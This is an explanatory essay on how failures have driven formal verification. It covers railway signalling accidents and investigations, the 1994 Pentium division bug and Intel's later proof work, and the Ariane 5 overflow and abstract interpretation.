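If accidents drive the use of proof, railways should have turned to it after their worst signalling failures. On 12 December 1988, around the time SACEM went into service, a commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London, killing 35 people. A technician rewiring a signal had left an old wire loose, and it touched a terminal and kept the signal from turning red when a train was on the track ahead. The design was correct, so a proof of it would not have revealed the fault. The public inquiry, led by Anthony Hidden, made 93 recommendations. The best known concerned working hours, independent testing of new wiring, and automatic train protection.

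The collision near Wenzhou in China on 23 July 2011, which killed 40 people, involved a design fault. Lightning blew a fuse in trackside control equipment, which kept using its last reading from before the failure. That reading showed an empty track, so the signals let a high-speed train run into the one ahead. A proof could have exposed the fault if the model had included the possibility that readings could stop and the specification had required the equipment to treat missing data as an occupied track. The government's investigation blamed the design, poor checks before the equipment went into use, and weak management. The authorities disciplined officials, lowered train speeds and ordered safety inspections across the network. Ter Beek and colleagues mention a later project that used a theorem prover on one scenario of the Chinese Train Control System, but they don't connect it with the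 collision.

Neither of the two more recent incidents hurt anyone, and both involved the European train control system, which sends speed limits by radio to a display in the driver's cab. The British near miss happened on 20 October 2017 on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's rail accident investigators, RAIB, describes how a signalling computer restarted overnight and failed to reload the temporary speed restrictions. The signallers' screen still showed them as loaded, and four trains ran without them. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, so road users would have had too little warning. The designer, Ansaldo STS, had intended the signallers to provide an independent check by looking at the screen, but a single failure could affect both the upload and the screen.

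RAIB made five recommendations, covering safety assurance, learning from software failures, recording data about them, and a technical repair. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), the official reply from the Office of Rail and Road, describes what followed. The supplier added memory that keeps the restrictions through a restart, and the industry produced a library of case studies and a new guide to the European standards. When asked how it learned from other railways' failures, Transport for London mentioned a project that had used role play to refresh the lessons of Clapham.

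Stewart also explains that tests of the repaired system were not a significant part of the case for its integrity, because testing cannot give a 100% guarantee of what software will do. The case relied instead on compliance with software development standards, which do not require a supplier to provide proof.

The fourth incident did lead investigators to ask for formal methods. On 22 December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes crossed from one track to another at La Milesse, near Le Mans, at 165 km/h. The switch was safe only up to 100 km/h, but the driver's display showed a limit of 170. The train stayed on the rails, but the jolt made a barman lose his balance. The driver mentioned it to his manager the next morning, and by that afternoon the line's maintainers had found the wrong speed in the signalling data.

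In its *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021), the French land transport accident bureau (BEA-TT) traced the error through a series of checks. Somebody had copied speed limits by hand from engineering drawings into a file and entered 170 instead of 100 for one switch. Two manual checks of the file missed the mistake. Two more compared the signalling system's data with the file, which was already wrong. A final, automated check covered every value, but it compared them with the results of the previous check. Simulator tests left out the speed limits for that switch, and no test train crossed it at commercial speed under the new signalling. The manual checks had found more than thirty other errors in data for the same control centre. A checker had corrected the same kind of mistake on two other switches, but he did not work on the La Milesse data, and nobody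 looked for more cases.

Several organisations told the investigators that testing every combination of signalling conditions was unrealistic. BEA-TT accepted this for trials on the track, but otherwise called the attitude worrying, dangerous and unacceptable, because formal methods could now check large sets of data against a specification. It recommended that the supplier, Hitachi Rail STS, study using formal methods to demonstrate that its signalling is safe, and invited other suppliers to do the same.

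The technique dated back to at least 2009, when RATP redesigned its data checker, OVADO, so that engineers could write rules about the data in B and apply them to different lines. Siemens had a similar tool. In a first trial, according to ter Beek and colleagues, it found four errors in data where only three had been planted. But a formal check would have helped at La Milesse only if it had compared the speeds with the engineering drawings or the shape of the switch. If the rule had been that every speed must match the file, the wrong speed would have passed again. A separate recommendation, that Hitachi stop errors in one check from spreading to the next, may therefore have been just as important.

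The recommendation on formal methods has had little visible effect. BEA-TT's *Suivi des actions mises en œuvre par les acteurs du système ferroviaire*, which records progress up to the end of 2025, still lists it as open. Hitachi had replied that it would look into the matter in future projects, and that formal proof was already planned for ARGOS, a new generation of SNCF interlockings. The French rail safety authority has heard nothing further since October 2021. CERTIFER, the independent assessor that had overlooked the gap in the tests, did produce a guidance note on assessing how configuration data is prepared, *Evaluation du processus de paramétrage* (2021).

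Ter Beek and colleagues report that proof work on ARGOS, including on Hitachi's interlockings, began in 2023 and was still under way in 2026. Hitachi had named ARGOS as a project where proof was already planned, so the incident didn't start that plan, though it may have strengthened it.

Hitachi's signalling business is the former Ansaldo STS, which supplied the Cambrian line and had also put its Line 3 controller in Paris through formal proof, using tools that RATP provided. This history suggests that a supplier's use of proof can depend heavily on the buyer. It is weak evidence, because it covers only one company and because the La Milesse error was in data, while the Paris proof concerned software.

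### How far failures explain the use of proof

Ter Beek and colleagues see a recurring pattern in railways, in which failures in operation expose gaps in verification and formal methods become the preferred way to fill them. Their own two main examples fit this pattern poorly. SACEM's faults were found before it entered service. La Milesse was a failure in operation, but the company that was urged to use formal methods has made no documented change in response. After Clapham, Wenzhou and the Cambrian incident, the main remedies were not formal methods.

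Their article also offers a narrower explanation, that railways adopted formal methods because of concrete evidence that proof caught faults testing could not. This explanation fits better because RATP had such evidence from SACEM and again each time it used PERF, and it owned the lines on which the faults would have appeared. An accident can provide the same kind of evidence, but often the cause turns out to be a wire, a fuse or a tired technician.

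Both explanations rest on a record that overrepresents successes. Ter Beek and colleagues know of no published account of a railway project that substantially failed to apply formal methods, so nobody can say how often a railway tried proof and gave it up. They suspect that such failures happened, because some pilot projects stopped without any visible adoption of their results. They have also seen large manufacturers absorb smaller ones and drop the smaller firms' formal methods in favour of a uniform process, though they offer this only as personal experience. They raise the possibility of unreported failures even though one of them works for CLEARSY, the company that sells Atelier B.

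Evidence on whether proof pays is scarce too. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one cost-benefit analysis of formal methods in railways, from the European project 4SECURail. It covered the software that hands trains over from one radio control centre to the next, and estimated the benefits at five times the costs to the infrastructure managers who run the tracks. In a 2020 survey of 130 formal methods experts, 58.5% said that the methods pay off in the medium and long term and another 15% said immediately, but people who specialise in formal methods are not neutral judges of them.

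The largest benefit in the 4SECURail analysis was time saved for passengers, which brings an infrastructure manager no income. A public operator may count it anyway, as RATP presumably did when it wanted more trains on line A. A company that counts only its own revenue would see a return smaller than five to one, and proof might cost it more than it gained.

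## The Pentium division bug, 1994: a recall and the proofs that followed

RATP could insist on proof because it was a large customer with its own experts, whereas Intel sold processors to millions of people who had never heard of formal verification. Intel came under pressure because of a mistake in the division circuit of the Pentium, its new flagship processor. The mistake injured nobody, and few users would ever have noticed it, but replacing the faulty chips cost Intel 475 million dollars. Since 1999, Intel has routinely proved its arithmetic circuits correct.

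### Dividing two bits at a time

Intel's previous processor, the 486, did long division in binary and produced one bit of the answer per step. For the Pentium, released in 1993, Intel chose a faster method called SRT, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the 1950s. The Pentium's version worked in base 4, so each step produced two bits.

In ordinary long division every digit has to be exactly right. SRT also allows negative digits, so that a later digit can correct one that was slightly too large. The Pentium's digits were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Let *r* be the amount still to be divided, measured in multiples of the divisor. At the start, *r* is the answer itself. At each step the chip picks a digit *q*, subtracts it, and multiplies what is left by 4:

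*r*′ = 4(*r* − *q*)

The largest *r* the method can handle is 8/3, because choosing the digit 2 then makes the next *r* 4(8/3 − 2) = 8/3. To keep *r* between −8/3 and 8/3, the method must choose a digit within 2/3 of *r* at each step. When *r* is 1.5, either 1 or 2 works.

The division that became the standard test for the bug is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. One valid series of digits begins like this:

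| Step | *r* | Digit | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33382 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33528 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.34113 | 1 | 1.3125 |
| 4 | 1.36451 | 1 | 1.328125 |
| 5 | 1.45803 | 1 | 1.332031 |
| 6 | 1.83214 | 2 | 1.333984 |
| 7 | −0.67144 | −1 | 1.333740 |
| 8 | 1.31424 | 1 | 1.333801 |

Each digit counts for a quarter as much as the one before. At step 6 the digit has to be 2, because 1.83 is too far from 1. That overshoots, and the −1 at step 7 brings the answer back down. Further steps home in on the correct result, but a faulty Pentium gave a different one:

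- Correct: 1.333820449136...
- Faulty Pentium: 1.333739068902...

The two agree only in their first four digits. Multiplying the faulty answer by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

Calculating *r* exactly at each step would itself be a division, so the chip used the first seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor to look up the digit in a table with 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries. This approximation works because the ranges for neighbouring digits overlap, but every entry the chip can reach must hold a valid digit.

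### Five missing entries or sixteen

Intel explained in 1994 that an engineer's script for copying the table into the chip had left out five entries. They should have held 2, but the chip read them as 0.

One of the five missing table entries covered remainders from 3.875 up to 4 and divisors from 1.4375 up to 1.5. The chip scales every divisor by a power of two to lie between 1 and 2, which turns 3,145,727 into about 1.4999995, just below the entry's upper limit of 1.5. Suppose the remainder is 3.9, so *r* is 2.6. The correct digit, 2, leaves 4(2.6 − 2) = 2.4, and the division can continue. The wrong digit, 0, leaves 4(2.6) = 10.4. The next digit can subtract at most 2, which leaves 4(10.4 − 2) = 33.6, and later digits can't correct the error. The answer is still roughly right because the earlier, more significant digits were correct.

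In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) reached a different conclusion about the cause. He examined the circuit under a microscope and worked out the table from the pattern of transistors. Sixteen entries were missing, all along the upper edge of the region for the digit 2. To save time, the chip kept each remainder as two numbers and added only their leading bits when it consulted the table, so it could read an entry one row too low. The designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by one row to allow for this, but Shirriff found that they had also lowered the top boundary, which should have stayed in place.

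Eleven of the sixteen gaps were harmless because other choices in the table happened to keep the remainder away from them. The chip could reach the other five only after several unlucky roundings in a row, which happens in about one of every nine billion random divisions.

Comparing the chip with the intended table would reveal a copying error but not a mathematical one. The Pentium had a built-in circuit for checking that the table held the intended values, but according to Shirriff those values were wrong. Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, gave a third account, in which engineers shrank the table shortly before release, relying on a faulty proof that this was safe. Shirriff doubts this account, partly because Colwell says the original table came from the 486, which had no such table.

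A proof that the table is correct needs an invariant, a condition that holds at every step of the division. Here the condition is that *r* stays between −8/3 and 8/3. For each entry, the engineer must prove that its digit keeps *r* in that range for every remainder and divisor that could lead to the entry. That proof would have failed at all sixteen gaps, including the eleven harmless ones, because the invariant alone doesn't show that the chip never reaches those eleven.

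Intel fixed the bug by putting a 2 in the gaps and in every unused entry above the boundary. This removed the table's jagged edge and reduced the circuit from 112 rows of transistors to 74.

### From an email to a recall

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, was using several computers to add up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. On 4 October 1994 he noticed that his Pentium and an older 486 gave different results. Nicely (2011) recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* that he spent the next weeks ruling out his own program, its compiler and the rest of the machine. He then confirmed the error on a Pentium on display in an office supply shop. Intel's technical support had no explanation after six days, so on 30 October he emailed about a dozen journalists and programmers.

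Intel had already found the bug in its own testing that May or June, and its engineers had quietly corrected the design for later chips. By 3 November, according to MathWorks's blog, the Norwegian programmer Terje Mathisen had confirmed the bug and posted a test program on the internet. Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, then studied the Pentium's wrong answers to work out how it did division, and found the pair of numbers used above. The trade press reported the bug on 7 November, and CNN reported it two weeks later.

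Intel offered new chips only to customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy, which made many of the others furious. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentiums and published its own estimate of the risk. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, compared the two companies' figures for somebody using a spreadsheet:

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
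| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

Most of the gap comes from the number of divisions. Gwennap pointed out that IBM had counted the same divisions again each time a spreadsheet recalculated, although a division that was correct once would always be correct. IBM also sold a rival processor, but it was partly right about the first row, because the numbers people use are not random. Rounding can turn 4.1 − 1.1 into a number just below 3, and Coe estimated that divisions by such numbers failed about once in 200,000. Still, Nicely thought Intel's estimate was closer to the truth, and Shirriff believes that Nicely was the only person who ever encountered the bug in actual work.

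Around 20 December 1994, Intel agreed to replace every faulty Pentium for anyone who asked, and on 17 January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million. Before Intel agreed to this, Gwennap had expected its replacement programme to cost less than $10 million. He thought a complete recall was impractical because he estimated that there were four to five million faulty chips and that replacing them would cost over a billion dollars.

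The cost therefore depended on how many customers demanded a new chip and had little to do with the harm. Anyone with an affected Pentium and a spreadsheet could type in (4195835/3145727)\*3145727 and get the same wrong answer, 4195579, every time. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, suggested to Shirriff that the outcry was so large because people could reproduce the error themselves. AECL had been able to tell hospitals that the Therac-25 could not have caused an overdose, but Intel could not credibly tell customers that they would never encounter an error they had already seen.

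For comparison, some of Intel's earlier 386 processors multiplied incorrectly, but only at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and speed. Intel labelled the bad ones as suitable for 16-bit software only and went on selling them. The bug caused some embarrassing headlines, but people soon forgot about it.

Software could not repair a faulty Pentium, because the lookup table and the microcode, the built-in instructions that control the chip, were both part of the silicon. Programmers could avoid the bug by checking each divisor and, if it could trigger the bug, multiplying both numbers by 7/8 before dividing. This slowed programs by less than 5%, but it helped only people who obtained new versions of their software, and everyone else needed a new chip.

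Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro of 1995, had a small memory for corrections to its microcode. Shirriff writes that Intel had added the memory for its own debugging, but realised after the division bug that it could also be used to fix chips already sold. Intel thus became better at repairing its products at about the same time as it began proving parts of them correct, and each of these somewhat reduces the need for the other.

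### What Intel had before 1994

Intel did not discover formal methods because of the recall. O'Leary (2016), in *Chips with Confidence*, gives a dated history of the company's work on arithmetic circuits:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | Intel and an industry research body fund university work on model checking and related techniques |
| Mid-1994 | Division bug found |
| Early 1995 | Intel sets up its own formal verification research group and hires O'Leary, among others |
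| 1995–1996 | The group proves properties of parts of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit |
| 1997 | Another arithmetic bug found, in the Pentium Pro |
| 1997–1998 | The group verifies the complete floating-point unit |
| 1999 | Routine use on products begins |

The floating-point unit is the part of a processor that calculates with fractions and very large or small numbers. O'Leary was a member of the group, but his dates are specific and fit other accounts. *Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel* (Fix, 2008) describes a separate effort, begun in 1990, to build model-checking tools for Intel's designers. Two leading processor teams used the resulting tool from 1995 to 1999. Such tools take years to build, so the designers would probably have had this one at about the same time without the bug.

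For arithmetic, the bug seems to have sped up work that Intel was already funding. The research had taken place mainly in universities, but within months of the bug Intel had its own staff working on its own circuits. McLellan (2019), in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, reports that management's reaction was "don't ever let this happen again". He was writing 25 years later on the website of a company that sells verification tools, so the wording may have changed in retelling. The second arithmetic bug, in 1997, may also have helped the group argue for verifying the whole unit.

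### Proving that a chip can divide

University researchers began studying the division circuit almost at once. Randal Bryant, whose earlier work Intel had helped fund, showed that existing methods could have found the bad entries by analysing a single division step. Edmund Clarke, Steven German and Xudong Zhao proved the SRT algorithm correct with a theorem prover, and a group at SRI International produced a proof covering both the general method and a specific lookup table. All three results appeared in 1996. The bug was already known, but the results answered the objection that proof could not cope with real arithmetic circuits. Zhao joined Intel's new group.

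The Pentium bug probably encouraged proof at AMD, Intel's main competitor, as well. AMD had suffered no such failure, but it had mocked Intel's in advertisements with lines such as "You don't have to double check your math", so it had an obvious reason to make sure its own arithmetic was correct. Its K5 processor divided by a different method from the Pentium's, which first approximates the reciprocal of the divisor. J Strother Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used the theorem prover ACL2 to show that the core of the K5's division program returned the exact quotient, correctly rounded, for every permitted pair of numbers. David Rusinoff later did the same for multiplication, division and square roots on AMD's K7.

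Arithmetic was also an unusually easy place to start. John Harrison, who did such proofs at Intel, notes in *Floating-point verification* that people already agreed on how the operations should behave, because an international standard, IEEE 754, defines most of them almost completely. AECL's engineers had no such ready-made specification for the Therac-25. Harrison adds that hardware designs are more modular than most software, that computers can do more of the proofs automatically, and that a hardware error often can't be patched. His proofs occasionally improved a product too. While checking the division programs for the Itanium processor, he and his colleagues noticed that a key theorem assumed more than it needed to, which let them design faster division programs.

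Intel's main technique was symbolic simulation, running a model of the circuit on variables instead of specific bits. For a circuit that adds two single bits, *p* and *q*, the simulation produces the carry as "*p* and *q*" and the sum as "*p* or *q*, but not both". One run therefore covers all four combinations of input values. An operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, far too many to test one by one.

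For multiplication, the formulas become too large to handle in one piece. Schubert, in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors*, describes how Intel's engineers divided up the proof for the Pentium 4:

1. Prove by simulation that the circuit forms each partial product correctly, as in multiplication on paper.
2. Prove by simulation that it adds and rounds the partial products correctly.
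3. Use a theorem prover to turn these facts about bits into facts about numbers.
4. Prove that, together, they make the output the true product, rounded as the standard requires.

The Pentium 4 was the first Intel processor on which engineers used formal verification widely. They proved all its floating-point operations correct, along with many properties of other parts of the chip. Before the first chips came back from the factory, the proofs had exposed 18 critical bugs that testing would probably have missed. Proof accounted for a tiny share of the 7,855 bugs that engineers found in the design before manufacture, but that share included errors that could have been very expensive, such as a rounding error in multiplication. Schubert reported in 2003 that nobody had yet found a design error in the parts that the proofs covered.

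### Dropping the tests

At that stage, proof was still an addition to testing, which made it hard to justify. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues explain that thorough testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit. A little formal verification then finds nothing new, and a lot of it finds only a few more bugs. Projects therefore used it only where an error would be so visible and costly that the extra work seemed worthwhile. After 1994, Intel's managers needed no convincing that arithmetic errors met that standard.

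For the Core i7, the team dropped coverage-driven testing of the execution cluster entirely and relied on proofs instead of doing both. The cluster is the part of the processor that carries out calculations, and it had over 2,700 different internal instructions. In coverage-driven testing, which is the normal practice, engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run random tests until they have reached them all. The team kept simple tests for early versions of the design, did a moderate amount of stress testing, and fell back on tests where the proofs were late.

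The verification took about twenty person-years and cost a small fraction of what the recall had. Five to eight people worked on it at a time, about as many as a testing team would have needed or slightly more. They reran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week because the design kept changing. They also turned the proofs' assumptions into checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip, which exposed many assumptions that needed correcting.

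Three bugs still got through to the first manufactured chips, and Intel had to fix them before the processor went on sale. One got through because the specification was incomplete, and another because nobody had finished the proof in time. The third came from an error in the rules for communicating with the memory system, which the cluster followed correctly. Every other cluster on the chip had more bugs at the same stage. The clusters differ in difficulty, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that dropping the tests did no serious damage.

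The Core i7 team could work this way because it had inherited proofs, tools and experience from the Pentium Pro, the Pentium 4 and the Core 2. Kaivola and colleagues doubt that a team starting from nothing could deliver results in time. O'Leary similarly says that the cost of verifying matters less than the cost of verifying again. By 2016, many of Intel's arithmetic proofs were modified versions of those written for the Pentium 4. The first proofs came soon after a very expensive failure, but reuse made it much cheaper to continue the work.

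### How long it lasted and how far it spread

The change at Intel easily passes the ten-year test. O'Leary reported in 2016 that Intel applied formal verification to the arithmetic and data-processing circuits of nearly all its processors and graphics chips. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), by Neta Bar Kama and Roope Kaivola of Intel, describes comprehensive verification of the execution cluster as standard practice on nearly all Core processors for two decades. In their slides for the paper, the two date Intel's focus on verifying arithmetic to the division bug.

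People at Intel also kept the bug's cost in mind. O'Leary cites a 2003 estimate, apparently internal, that a similar bug could by then cost 12 billion dollars because the company was selling so many more chips.

After two decades of correct arithmetic, Intel's processors were still vulnerable to Spectre and Meltdown, security weaknesses that researchers made public in 2018. These weaknesses let a program infer secret data from side effects of how a processor works ahead, even when every calculation gives the right answer. The arithmetic proofs could not detect them because their specifications covered only results. Bar Kama and Kaivola adapted one of the proof tools, Intel's symbolic simulation, to look for data that might leak from the execution cluster, and found potential leaks that nobody had known about.

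Adoption was much slower outside the areas where Intel had specialists. Fix reports that designers struggled to write properties that did more than repeat design details, and had to update them constantly. Use became widespread only after designers could write properties directly into their code and check them in ordinary simulations as well as by proof. Intel donated its language for writing properties to a standards body, and major parts of it became part of two industry standards, so the work also benefited other companies.

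Even so, KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues complained in *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* that Intel's experts worked in small targeted areas and covered only a small part of what they could have verified. They said other engineers feared the methods and managers didn't know how to measure progress or returns. The team trained 85 engineers in Intel's graphics division, who found more than 80 bugs within about three months in a design that had already passed a major testing milestone. Intel had as much experience of formal verification as any company in the industry, but some two decades after the recall, the division bug had evidently done little to persuade its graphics designers to use these methods.

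Seger (2015), in *Formal Hardware Verification*, reports that Intel ran 100% of each design through equivalence checking, a form of formal verification that proves two descriptions of a circuit, such as the designer's code and the transistor layout, behave identically. Equivalence checking needs no separate specification, and ordinary designers can run it. If Shirriff is right, it would not have caught the division bug, because both descriptions would have contained the same wrong table.

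This makes surveys of the industry harder to interpret. Siemens' *Part 11*, a commentary on its 2012 survey, warns that people use "formal verification" for both equivalence checking and property checking, which compares a design with a statement of what it should do. Property checking is closer to the proofs that followed the Pentium bug. An earlier Siemens survey found that adoption of property checking grew by 53% between 2007 and 2010. Siemens' *2024 Wilson Research Group IC/ASIC functional verification trend report* (2024) describes adoption of formal verification as still growing. Siemens sells verification tools, but there is little reason to doubt the upward trend.

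Greater use of formal verification has not meant more chips that work the first time. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of respondents designing custom chips said their first manufactured version needed no further revision, down from 14.4% in 2024. The summary of the findings, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), points to more complicated designs, with more processors, more software and stricter safety and security requirements, but warns against drawing causal conclusions from the results. Chips can also need revision because they use too much power or run too slowly, which a proof of correct division would not prevent.

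## Ariane 5, 1996: an overflow and the tools built to find such errors

On 4 June 1996, seventeen months after Intel announced the cost of its recall, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first launch, with nobody on board. The cause was again an arithmetic error, in which a number grew too large for the memory set aside for it. Unlike the gaps in Intel's table, such an overflow is an error that abstract interpretation can find without a specification. The theory already existed in 1996, and within a few years companies were selling tools based on it.

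### Forty seconds

The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, set up an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which took about five weeks. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, traced the explosion to the two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software. The failure unfolded like this:

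1. Both units were still running an alignment program, which calculated a number called the horizontal bias. This number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on its predecessor, Ariane 4.
2. The program converted the bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off the bias passed that limit, and the conversion caused an error.
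3. The specification told a unit to shut down after any error. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason.
4. As it failed, the active unit sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated the data as flight measurements and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket veered so sharply that aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

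The alignment program served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running so that, if the countdown paused in its last seconds, the launch team could resume without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need it, but the engineers left it in because they preferred not to change software that had worked on Ariane 4.

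They had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow when converted. They protected only four, to keep the unit's processor below 80% of its capacity. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the bias on Ariane 4. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the units, and Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the reasoning.

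Testing missed the error for a related reason. The engineers simulated complete flights many times, but after a 1992 decision they used a software stand-in for the inertial units. After the explosion, they ran the real software with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

The backup did not help because it could protect only against random hardware faults. Colin O'Halloran, a member of the board, recalls in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) that somebody at the inquiry was relieved it was "just the software".

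### Who paid, and what the board recommended

Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about 1.9 billion francs, or 370 million dollars, and a year's delay. Press reports cited by Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, gave half a billion dollars and added that the loss was uninsured. Both figures are close to what the Pentium bug cost Intel. Intel paid for its own mistake, whereas most of the Ariane 5 loss fell on the governments that funded the programme, which CNES managed for ESA. Scientists also lost four research satellites whose instruments had taken years to prepare. ESA rebuilt the satellites and launched them in 2000.

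The investigators could identify the faulty line of code, but they could not identify one party as solely responsible. The supplier of the inertial units had followed its specification, and partners at several contractual levels had together chosen which variables to protect. The rocket could not be recovered, but the engineers could correct the software before the next launch.

The board made fourteen recommendations. The main ones answered particular weaknesses:

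| Weakness | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Alignment program ran in flight for no purpose | Switch it off at lift-off, and run nothing in flight that isn't needed |
| Units shut down after an error | Never let a sensor stop sending its best estimate |
| Specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory | Put trajectory data in specifications and test requirements |
| Simulations left out the real units | Simulate the whole system before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible |
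| Nobody had established how large the bias could become | Check all hidden assumptions, and verify the range of every variable |
| Reviews missed the problem | Bring in outsiders, and examine the substance of arguments |
| Many partners shared the decisions | Set clear lines of authority and responsibility |

None of the board's fourteen recommendations mentions formal proof. Lions wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods can demonstrate that it is correct, but most of the methods he listed were tests and reviews. The closest to proof is the instruction to verify the range of every variable, which abstract interpretation does. The first changes followed the board's emphasis on testing. According to *A Bug and a Crash*, an article written before the second launch, the project appointed a "software architect" to oversee more intensive and realistic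 ground simulations.

### Following a range to the conversion

A simplified alignment program can show how abstract interpretation finds an overflow. The program sets the bias *b* to zero at lift-off. Once a second for 40 seconds, it adds the latest increase, *d*, to *b* and then converts *b* to a 16-bit integer, which holds values from −32,768 to 32,767. In this example, *d* is at most 200 on Ariane 4 and 1,000 on Ariane 5. These limits are invented, but they keep the real fivefold difference.

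The analyser keeps track of the range of values that *b* could have. To add two ranges, it adds their lower ends and their upper ends, so on Ariane 4 the range after two seconds is

[0, 200] + [0, 200] = [0, 400]

The result of the analysis depends on what the engineer assumes about *d*:

| | Ariane 4 | Ariane 5 | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of *d* | 0 to 200 | 0 to 1,000 | unlimited |
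| *b* after 1 second | 0 to 200 | 0 to 1,000 | unlimited |
| *b* after 2 seconds | 0 to 400 | 0 to 2,000 | unlimited |
| *b* after 40 seconds | 0 to 8,000 | 0 to 40,000 | unlimited |
| Does *b* always fit in 16 bits? | yes, proved | not proved | not proved |
| Result | no alarm | alarm | alarm |

On Ariane 5 the top of the range passes 32,767 in the 33rd second, and the analyser raises an alarm at the conversion. The programmer can add a guard that uses 32,767 if *b* is above 32,767 and converts *b* otherwise. Then *b* is at most 32,767 whenever the conversion takes place, so the analyser narrows the range to 0 to 32,767 and the alarm disappears. In the last column, this guard isn't enough because *b* could still be below −32,768, so the programmer has to add a second guard for the lower limit.

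The alarm might also be false. Suppose Ariane 5 gains 1,000 a second for only the first 20 seconds and 200 a second after that. Then *b* never exceeds 24,000, which fits. But an analyser given only the limit of 1,000 on *d* still computes a maximum of 40,000. If the analyser can't determine when the program stops, the top of its computed range grows at every step, and it eventually treats the range as having no upper limit, a shortcut called widening. That would raise an alarm even on Ariane 4.

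The proof in the Ariane 4 column is valid, but it does not apply to Ariane 5. One way to avoid this problem is to assume very little about the inputs. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues note in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that an analyser can let an input take any value its hardware register can hold, since well-designed software should cope with a broken sensor. With that assumption, an analyser would have flagged the conversion years before Ariane 5 flew. However, the engineers' own analysis had already identified the variable as one of seven at risk, and they decided that it was harmless. They could have dismissed an alarm from a tool for the same reason.

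### A fault in the code, or in what the engineers reused?

Computer scientists soon disagreed about what kind of mistake this was. Lions blamed specification and design errors in the software. Jézéquel and Meyer thought the programmers had done little wrong. They considered it reasonable not to check for something you have proved impossible, and the overflow was impossible on Ariane 4. They blamed the reuse of the software on another rocket without a precise statement of what it required.

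Jézéquel and Meyer proposed Design by Contract, in which programmers write the requirements of each routine into the code. Here the contract would state that the horizontal bias must not exceed a certain maximum. They believed that this would probably have prevented the crash, because any competent review team would have checked that the rest of the software kept to the contract. Meyer had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since his company sold Eiffel, a programming language built around such contracts.

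*Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) pointed out that the contract proposed in "Put it in the contract" was wrong. It applied to a number that was already an integer, whereas the rocket's software failed while converting a floating-point number into one. It also set an upper limit but no lower one. Even a correct contract might not have helped, since the partners had deliberately left out the trajectory that reviewers would have needed to check it. Garlington thought that a test of the complete system would have exposed the problem without any contracts, and Lions's findings support him.

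Le Lann, a researcher at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, denied that there was a software error. He argued that the program had calculated the bias correctly, but the space reserved for storing the result was too small. The space needed depends on how fast the rocket flies, a question of physics that he thought programmers couldn't be expected to answer. If engineers had built the same conversion in hardware, he argued, the rocket would still have exploded and the board would have blamed a hardware design error. He wanted systems engineers to write down every assumption about the rocket and its surroundings, and to prove that the overall design works under those assumptions before anyone starts programming. His position is close to Leveson's view that most software accidents begin with flawed requirements. Le Lann had helped develop a method of this kind, but he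 accepted that such methods were too new to blame the Ariane engineers for not using one.

Whether the software was "reused" is open to dispute. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005), citing a paper by O'Halloran, explains that the earlier inertial units had mechanical gyroscopes and programs in assembly language, and that the engineers rewrote the software in Ada when they switched to laser gyroscopes. They had therefore reused old requirements, not old code. The board's best guess was that the calculation that overflowed had made sense only for mechanical gyroscopes, in which case Ariane 4 no longer needed it either.

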